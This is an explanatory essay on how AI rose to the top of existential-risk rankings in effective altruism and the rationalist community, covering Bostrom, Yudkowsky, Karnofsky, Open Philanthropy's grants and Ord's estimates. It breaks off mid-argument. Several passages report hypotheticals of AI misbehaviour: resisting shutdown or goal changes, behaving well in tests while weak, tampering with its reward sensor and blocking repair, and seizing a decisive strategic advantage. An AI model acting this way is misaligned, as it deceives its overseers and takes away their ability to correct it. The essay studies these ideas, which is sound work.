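# How AI became the leading existential risk in effective altruism and the rationalist community

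## Early rankings of existential risks, 2000 to 2012

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes permanent loss of potential, a world government that halted all progress forever would count even if nobody died, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because the survivors could eventually rebuild.

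Two communities with many members in common have done much of the ranking of existential risks. Effective altruism is a movement, organised from about 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In what they call cause prioritization, its members compare whole problems, such as malaria and pandemics, before deciding where to donate or work. The rationalist community grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and the essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, published there. Today both communities rank artificial intelligence first among existential risks, but around 2000 the few people who drew up such lists put nanotechnology and nuclear war above it.

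The change depended on two questions that are easy to confuse but need separate answers. The first is why existential risk should take priority over causes such as poverty, and the second is why AI should take priority over other existential risks.

### Why survival might outrank poverty

The short answer to the poverty question, in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, is that a civilisation which survives keeps the chance to solve its other problems, and one that goes extinct does not. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity within effective altruism.) Bostrom had put numbers to the thought in 2013. Suppose the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each of them lives for a century. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2, or 10^16 future lives, without counting any settlement of space or any minds that run on computers. Now suppose somebody cuts the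 risk of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

By this estimate, a reduction in existential risk too small to detect is worth a hundred million lives, which no malaria programme can match. This reasoning is a large part of the appeal of longtermism, the view that affecting the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

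The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such figures are much too high. His paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with Bostrom's own calculation. Surviving this century secures the next billion years only if humanity also survives all the centuries in between. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% in every century, people who get through this one can expect about nine more, which at a billion lives a century is 9 × 10^9 lives. Multiplying by 10^-8 then gives 90 lives rather than a hundred million. To restore the original figure, a longtermist has to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall almost to nothing. The risk may follow that pattern, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't establish that it will.

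Even if accepted in full, the figure of a hundred million lives gives no reason to work on AI in particular, because an engineered plague or an asteroid that killed everyone would forfeit the same 10^16 lives. When the stakes are equal, the choice between two risks depends on how far an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would lower the probability of each. Effective altruists judge this by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the size of the problem, which among extinction risks mostly means its probability. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it, which they reason matters because the first researchers in a field pick up the easiest gains. Tractability is how much of the problem more work would solve. Bostrom anticipated part of this in 2002, when he wrote that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if it is probable and if human action can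 change the probability.

Asteroids show how the tests work. By Bostrom's figures, a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, or 0.02% a century, and it would probably take a larger one to cause extinction. A perfect asteroid defence would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by less than 0.02 percentage points per century. Cutting a 5% risk by one hundredth would reduce it by 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who believed that AI carried a risk of around 5%, that hardly anybody was working on it, and that such work could achieve at least a little had a reason to consider AI first.

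### Yudkowsky's change of view

The worry about intelligent machines is older than either community. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace it to Alan Turing in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky welcomed this idea as a teenager. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so he thought the sooner somebody built one, the better.

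In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its declared purpose, according to US tax filings quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" implied that an unfriendly one was possible. Yudkowsky went further in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design that treated it as an open question whether a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world. The Institute dropped its original mission statement in 2007. By 2010 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

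Yudkowsky's position changed in stages, from building AI, to building it only if certain conditions were met, to warning that those conditions were very hard to meet. He harshly criticized his original position in posts he wrote in 2008, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", which he later collected in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017).

Yudkowsky (2008) made his fullest early case for putting AI first in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), was ready two years earlier.

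Yudkowsky begins with the range of possible minds. Human brains are all built to much the same plan, so people can usually guess a stranger's motives by consulting their own. "Artificial intelligence" covers a much wider range of minds. On a map of all possible minds, he wrote, humans would fill one tiny circle in a corner, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People therefore can't predict what an AI would want by asking what a clever human would want.

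Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would be hostile, and his argument does not imply it. He coined the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for inferring what a machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it might have no motive to. People commit the fallacy when they infer that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, merely because it could. His argument supports the more modest claim that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, so somebody has to design it in. That claim does not establish how often designers would fail. Engineers do not pick designs at random, so the number of strange minds that could exist is little guide to which ones they will build.

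An AI that could program well might rewrite its own code, become a better programmer, and rewrite it again. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In the reactor, *k* was the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. At *k* = 0.9994, one improvement leads on average to a chain of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the process stops. At *k* = 1.0006, the expected chain has no end. A small, smooth change in the machine could therefore produce a sudden leap in its abilities, too fast for anyone to correct a mistake in its goals, and the first AI to pass *k* = 1 might decide the future for everybody.

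This shows how a leap could happen, but it would happen only if *k* stayed above one. It might not, because in most fields the easy improvements run out and the rest get harder. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming large jumps: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and he thought such jumps probable. The first two are sensible rules for an engineer, but only the third bears on how likely disaster is, and he admitted that he had no precise calculation behind it. Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, disputed that third claim with him on the blog in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations that spread from firm to firm, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Neither persuaded the other. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects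 their exchange ("foom" is slang for the sudden leap).

Yudkowsky compared AI with other risks only at the end of the chapter, where he concluded that safe AI should come before nanotechnology if there was any choice. He argued that if humanity developed advanced nanotechnology first and survived, it would still have to face AI, and vastly cheaper computing power would make an AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. If humanity built a safe superintelligence first, the system could help with nanotechnology and nearly every other danger.

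This argument works even if AI is not the most likely cause of extinction, as long as success with AI would help with the other risks and success with them would not help with AI. If the claim is right, it also partly answers the objection to Bostrom's arithmetic, because a safe superintelligence is one of the few things anyone has proposed that could lower the risk in all later centuries at once. But the same premise is also a reason to hurry, since each year without safe AI leaves humanity exposed to the other risks for longer. The young Yudkowsky had believed something similar.

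Of the three tests, the chapter does best on neglectedness. As of January 2006, Yudkowsky could find no major works on the subject to cite, and he called the group of researchers and donors concerned with existential risk "presently tiny". The chapter is weakest on tractability. Yudkowsky reasonably argued that nobody should declare the problem insoluble before trying to solve it, but he had no method to offer, and he judged neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, too opaque for the purpose. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publicly doubted that the Institute's work was reducing the danger at all.

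### The first lists and surveys

Bostrom's 2002 paper may contain the first ranking of existential risks by probability, and AI is not at the top. He sorted the risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch" humanity survives but never develops further, in a "shriek" it develops into something narrow and undesirable, and in a "whimper" the things people value slowly disappear. Among the bangs, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He thought self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which could eat the biosphere, would be considerably easier to build than to defend against. Nuclear war came second. The possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down came third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus.

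The entry on AI is a single paragraph, with the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom attached no probability to this or any other entry, and he offered the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim. He did say that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%. Fourth place also understates how much AI worried him. A flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, as does a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world, and he gave the shrieks "substantial probability". Without numbers, nobody can combine these entries to work out where AI ranked overall.

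Six years later, in July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100 in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, and the table below gives the main ones. Its last column divides the figure for extinction by the figure for a billion deaths, as a rough measure of how likely participants thought a disaster on that scale was to go on to kill everyone.

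| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

AI ranks last in this table as a potential cause of a million deaths, but ties with nanotechnology weapons for first as a potential cause of extinction. Respondents evidently thought an AI catastrophe was fairly unlikely but would kill everyone if it happened, whereas a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors.

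Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of the blanks meant zero. People who travel to a conference on catastrophe are also unlikely to represent wider opinion. The respondents had concrete proposals for policymakers on nuclear weapons, such as smaller arsenals and less highly enriched uranium, and they wanted international governance and early detection for biotechnology. They disagreed about AI and the other emerging technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, and others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands.

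Most users who answered LessWrong's annual surveys did not name AI as the disaster they feared most. In 2011, 194 of 1,090 respondents (17.8%) named an engineered pandemic and 180 (16.5%) named unfriendly AI. The gap widened in 2012, when the survey drew 1,195 responses. That year 23% chose an engineered pandemic, 14.5% environmental collapse, 13.5% unfriendly AI and 13.1% nuclear war. About a third of the 2012 respondents had no account on the site, so not all were committed followers of Yudkowsky. But in 2011 about 38% said they had read at least three quarters of his main essays, more than twice the share who picked AI.

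The wording of the 2012 LessWrong survey question probably lowered AI's ranking. It asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100, which differs from Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. A plague that killed 95% of people would meet the survey's threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt civilisation within a few centuries. The

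threshold also excluded some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny that killed one person in twenty. In the Oxford questionnaire, engineered pandemics were rated likelier than AI to cause a billion deaths (10% to 5%) but less likely to cause extinction (2% to 5%), and the LessWrong threshold fell between those two outcomes. Some of the LessWrong respondents who voted for a pandemic might well have chosen AI if the question had been about extinction.

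The question also did not cover neglectedness or tractability. A respondent could think a pandemic was the most likely disaster and still give to AI research because governments already spend money on disease. But in 2012 at least three quarters of respondents reported giving nothing to the Singularity Institute or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, so the average of $309 a year across all respondents came from a small number of large gifts.

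Nanotechnology had topped Bostrom's list in 2002 and tied with AI at Oxford in 2008, but only about 4% of respondents chose it in both LessWrong surveys. The respondents were different people answering a different question, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The most likely reason for it is that the forecasts relied on a machine that could build things atom by atom, and no one had managed to invent one. AI had risen relative to nanotechnology even though no one had produced new evidence that AI itself was more dangerous.

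## From Karnofsky's objections to Open Philanthropy's grants, 2012 to 2017

Holden Karnofsky's doubts about the Singularity Institute mattered because he later had a great deal of money to give away. He and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven results. A side project they began there in 2011 grew into Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). It is the largest funder in effective altruism and draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to support the Institute, but by 2017 he had made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy and was joining the board of OpenAI.

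In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the topic off. But he didn't think the Institute was a good place to send money. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, they said it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised somewhat more, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for extra funding, but expected to need several million dollars a year once they had a team that could build a Friendly AI. Karnofsky replied that he was far from convinced they had the right team or approach.

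The staff mentioned Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for somebody who could rebut the Institute's ideas and found nobody. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the phone call and emails that followed. Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared his position to having a terminal disease, when funding research makes sense even if it may be premature. Karnofsky thought the research was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the call too, and doubted that the words "friendly" and "unfriendly" would apply to whatever people ended up building.

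### The 2012 critique and the replies

Karnofsky set out his objections at length on LessWrong in 2012. He thought that even if the Institute designed a superintelligence, wrote a proof that it was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent people check the proof, switching the machine on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time. The designers might have described human values wrongly, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world, and nobody could have tested the theory first. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard to build and said that research could reduce the danger but not eliminate it. The remaining dispute was therefore about whether there was something safer to build.

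Karnofsky distinguished between tools and agents. A tool works like Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent carries out the best-scoring action itself. Nearly all the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool, and he saw no reason why a very intelligent program should be different. He argued that a tool would have no aim of its own to pursue, and so no motive to trick the user, and that it could even help researchers work out how to make a safe agent.

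Yudkowsky answered that somebody would have to turn "just show the user a plan" into mathematics, however safe it sounds in English. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program is built to favour answers that turn out to be accurate, and it reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people would struggle to check plans much cleverer than their own. If a program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as promised. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful than tools, so even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh might build an agent.

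Muehlhauser's prediction has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, because customers want systems that do work, not just describe it. This shows that people would not stick to tools, but not that tools would have been just as dangerous or that the Institute's research was going to make agents safe.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute relied too heavily on one scenario for the future. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Muehlhauser replied with a more general argument that did not require a sudden leap in machines' abilities. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds of a good outcome. This argument is easier to believe than the original scenario, but it is a weaker reason to fund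 any particular research programme.

The Institute said least in defence of its competence. Karnofsky pointed to the lack of endorsements from experts, the lack of inventions or other impressive achievements, and a theft of $118,000 in 2009. He also saw no evidence that the staff were as unusually rational as they seemed to believe. Muehlhauser conceded most of the complaints about the past. Some of his reforms, such as a donor database and a strategic plan, came from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit.

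*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post that collects his lesser objections, includes the objection that other dangers to humanity might be closer than AI. Muehlhauser thought AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would face, but he gave little of his evidence. He had a better argument for its severity, which was that people with stocked bunkers might survive a plague or a nuclear war, but a superintelligence could go and look for them. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford questionnaire seem to have had a similar thought.

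### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) made the case for worrying about AI again, this time with an Oxford professor as its author and a university press as its publisher. Two of the several steps in its argument come from an earlier paper.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom had named the first step the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill at these and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The young Yudkowsky had assumed the opposite, and some philosophers think that a fully rational mind would do what is right. Bostrom replied that a machine might not be fully rational in that sense and still be very good at planning, which is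 what makes it dangerous.

Like Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, the thesis doesn't show that dangerous minds are likely. Bostrom argued for that separately, claiming that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to program than anything resembling human values.

Bostrom's second step, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals give a machine reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The sand-counter will count less sand if somebody switches it off or gives it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would help it count more. He claimed only that this holds for many agents in many situations. An agent with no goals beyond the next minute would have little reason to protect itself, and one that needed partners might change its own goals so that those partners could trust it.

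The third step concerns speed. Bostrom expressed the pace of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the machine improves exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the machine improves at a steady rate. The formula made Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement more precise but couldn't settle it, because nobody had measured how recalcitrance would change.

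If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the leading project could pull far ahead before its rivals caught up. Bostrom called a lead large enough to take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". A machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so passing every test would be poor evidence that it was safe. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that none of this requires the machine to be conscious. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, and that people would probably get only one chance to avoid it.

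Most of these ideas were already in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter or in other work from the same circle. Bostrom separated them, so a critic could say which step was wrong, and explained how each proposed method of control might fail. He did not claim that superintelligence was near, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong". The book contained no experiment in which an AI system behaved as he feared, so the evidence for the danger in 2014 was still almost entirely theoretical.

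It also treated the danger mainly as a technical problem. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that solving Bostrom's control problem would not remove the danger. If competition rewarded the firms that put growth above everything else, machines could do exactly what the firms that owned them required and still ruin most people.

Bostrom's book raised the subject's standing more than its theoretical novelty would suggest. Elon Musk, whom Bostrom thanks in the acknowledgements, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither was an AI researcher. But in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity Tallinn had helped found, held a conference in Puerto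 Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with people worried about the technology. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for such research.

The letter was broad enough that people could sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument. Some critics did not consider the matter a debate. One told The New Yorker, in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that it was "really about religion". A religious appeal may explain why some people find Bostrom's argument attractive, but it does not show where the argument is wrong.

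### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In 2016, Karnofsky explained his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. For years he had assumed that any important topic has experts. Since few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments, he inferred that the experts knew of strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that the objections concerned tools and agents.

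He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought it made much the same case as the Institute, but more clearly, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. After the Puerto Rico conference, he concluded that the hidden objections did not exist.

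Progress in AI also undermined Karnofsky's case for tools. Interest was growing in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, and he came to think this might make agents easier to build than tools. His tools had also depended on people being able to see how a system reached its answers, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made that very hard.

This was a reasonable way to change his mind, because he had made a prediction and it had failed. But the failed prediction mostly removed a reason for thinking the Institute wrong. If researchers had barely thought about the argument, their lack of a ready objection is weak evidence that it is sound. Karnofsky came to believe that there were no real experts on the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of the Institute, which had become the Machine Intelligence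 Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He had also come to trust effective altruists more, and so gave more weight to the arguments they favoured. He acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber".

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The same month, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He then applied the tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

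He judged AI exceptionally important because he could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world in that time and had so wide a gap between its best and worst outcomes. The risks he considered included misuse by terrorists or authoritarian governments, as well as accidents with systems that pursued the wrong goals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives. A 10% chance of arrival within 20 years then implies a 0.5% risk over that period, about 25 times the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth in a century. Karnofsky gave no such figure, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely.

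Karnofsky had worried that AI risk might no longer be neglected, because Musk's gift and the open letter had come just before he changed his mind. Open Philanthropy surveyed the field and found only a few organisations working on the risks, whose staff included few mainstream AI researchers. Musk, the largest private donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI laboratory.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work could be useless. By 2016 he could point to technical problems that researchers might start on immediately. One came from systems that learned to play Atari games by maximizing their score. A much more capable system, rewarded for a real-world task, might learn to tamper with the sensor that records its reward and then stop anyone from repairing it. It might behave perfectly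 in testing because it had not yet learned how to do this. Even if particular projects failed, Karnofsky thought that funding them would train people who might be useful later.

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, looking especially for sceptics, and held 25 conversations. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent ones who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

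### Pascal's mugging

Many of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, because the Institute's goal was so important. He called this argument Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky had coined in 2007. In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You are almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. If you decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes, you have to pay. The Institute's staff agreed with Karnofsky that this kind of argument was a bad reason to donate.

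The dispute reached a wider audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews reported for Vox on EA Global, a conference of effective altruists at Google's offices in California. He found that AI risk dominated a movement he associated with global poverty. He objected that nobody understands such risks well enough to tell one minuscule probability from another, although the whole case for reducing them can depend on the difference. With the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation, a donation that reduces the risk of extinction by 10^-12 saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but one that reduces it by 10^-20 saves only one ten-thousandth of a life. Matthews also noted that the movement was full of computer scientists and had concluded that the world needed more computer science.

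The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. Tallinn had put it in double digits, and Muehlhauser denied that the Institute's case relied on a small chance. This answers people who think a catastrophe is far-fetched, but a donor also needs to know how likely a donation is to prevent one, and that probability could be very small even if the danger is large.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, had addressed this in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post. He argued that a single vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. A one in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point reduces the risk by one in a billion in expectation (10^-7 × 10^-2 = 10^-9). Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve that. With about 7 billion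 people alive, that would save seven lives in expectation. A generous donor could probably save more by giving to malaria charities for a lifetime, so on these numbers the case for reducing existential risk still depended on counting future generations.

Karnofsky said he was willing to act on small probabilities, and would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate. But he would not act on a number he had no idea how to estimate, and he felt that way about the Institute's chance of success. This is a better objection than saying the odds are long, and a high estimate of the danger does not answer it. Between 2010 and 2016 Karnofsky found reasons to think that work on AI risk could succeed, including specific technical problems and capable researchers willing to work on them, but he still could not calculate how much any of it would reduce the risk.

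### The first grants

Open Philanthropy's first large grant in the field, in 2015, added about $1.2 million to the research programme that Musk was funding through the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky would not have taken part if his own nontechnical staff had been choosing the projects, but a panel of experts chose them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its technical research. It gave $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total for the cause at around $7.5 million by then.

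In March 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the main benefit would come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a laboratory at the forefront of research would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. It wanted some say in how such a laboratory behaved.

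Most of OpenAI's work consisted of making AI more capable, so money for general support could bring dangerous systems closer as well as make them safer. The grant therefore made sense only if the benefit of Karnofsky's influence outweighed the harm of any acceleration the money caused. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secret, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

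There were also close personal ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei, who had been on the 2011 call with Tallinn, and Paul Christiano were now researchers at OpenAI. Both advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it announced the grant. It also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two laboratories that best fitted its aims. Outsiders could see the conflict of interest from the disclosure, but could not get from it an independent judgement of whether OpenAI was the right choice.

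## The case put into numbers, 2018 to 2022

When Open Philanthropy began funding OpenAI in 2017, the fullest argument for putting AI first was still Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hardly anyone had checked it step by step for mistakes. Over the next few years, a handful of people in and around effective altruism did so, and some of them found the argument less rigorous than its influence suggested. Others in the same circle began estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. These estimates let people compare AI directly with nuclear war or a plague, which Bostrom's 2002 list had not.

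### Doubts from inside the movement

Ben Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, he accepted that AI might change the world as much as farming or industry had, but questioned whether that should affect what anyone does today, since people may be unable to steer even an enormously important technology. Someone in eighteenth-century England who foresaw the importance of steam power might still have found nothing useful to do about it. To justify prioritising AI, effective altruists needed to identify a particular disaster that work done now could make less likely.

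The usual candidate was a machine with badly chosen goals. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said the argument for this risk relied on thought experiments and vague concepts, such as "optimization power". Its usual scenario had one system advancing far ahead while the rest of the world stood still. It also gave a lot of weight to how hard it is to write down what humans want, although machine learning systems already learn behaviour that nobody can write down, such as recognising a face.

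According to 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel still supported the field's expansion and thought working on AI was among the best ways to affect the long-term future. He complained that scrutiny had lagged behind the millions of dollars and the many careers already committed. The two views are compatible, because a poorly understood danger can be worth researching even if the best-known argument for it is flawed, but they give less support to the claim that AI is the largest danger.

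A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, blamed a shortage of good critics. According to the reply, machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't spend time on them. That would also explain the lack of strong objections, which was part of why Karnofsky had changed his mind.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, noticed that people still worried about AI but had changed their reasons. *Superintelligence* combined the problem of giving machines the right goals with a sudden jump in their abilities, and Adamczewski thought the book's argument depended on the jump. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers on AI risk, had since argued that machines with the wrong goals could take control of the future from humans even if progress was gradual. Other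 people worried about dangers that don't involve wrong goals, such as criminals misusing AI, or AI making war between great powers more likely. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference that January, one participant counted at least six separate arguments and thought a person could accept any of them while rejecting the rest.

People who give up one of six arguments for a conclusion can still hold it, but they should become less confident unless they have found another argument as good. The sudden jump in AI abilities was an important argument because it was why Bostrom thought humanity would get only one chance. If abilities rise gradually, engineers may see small failures and correct them before large ones occur. Adamczewski argued only that people worried about AI should make clear which arguments had actually persuaded them, not that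 the worry was mistaken.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) acknowledged some of this drift but wrote that the central thought had hardly changed for him and various people he knew. It was that advanced AI agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower humans if their goals were wrong. He did not think this argument depended on a sudden jump.

### Ord's table

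Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism, put numbers on the whole range of existential risks in *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. He explained them that month in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. His main estimates for the next hundred years were:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe | As a percentage |
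|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers of human origin, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
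| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. He assumed that people will respond as the dangers become more obvious. If humanity mostly went on ignoring them, he would have put the total at one in three.

He described the figure for AI as the product of two others:

50% × 20% = 10%.

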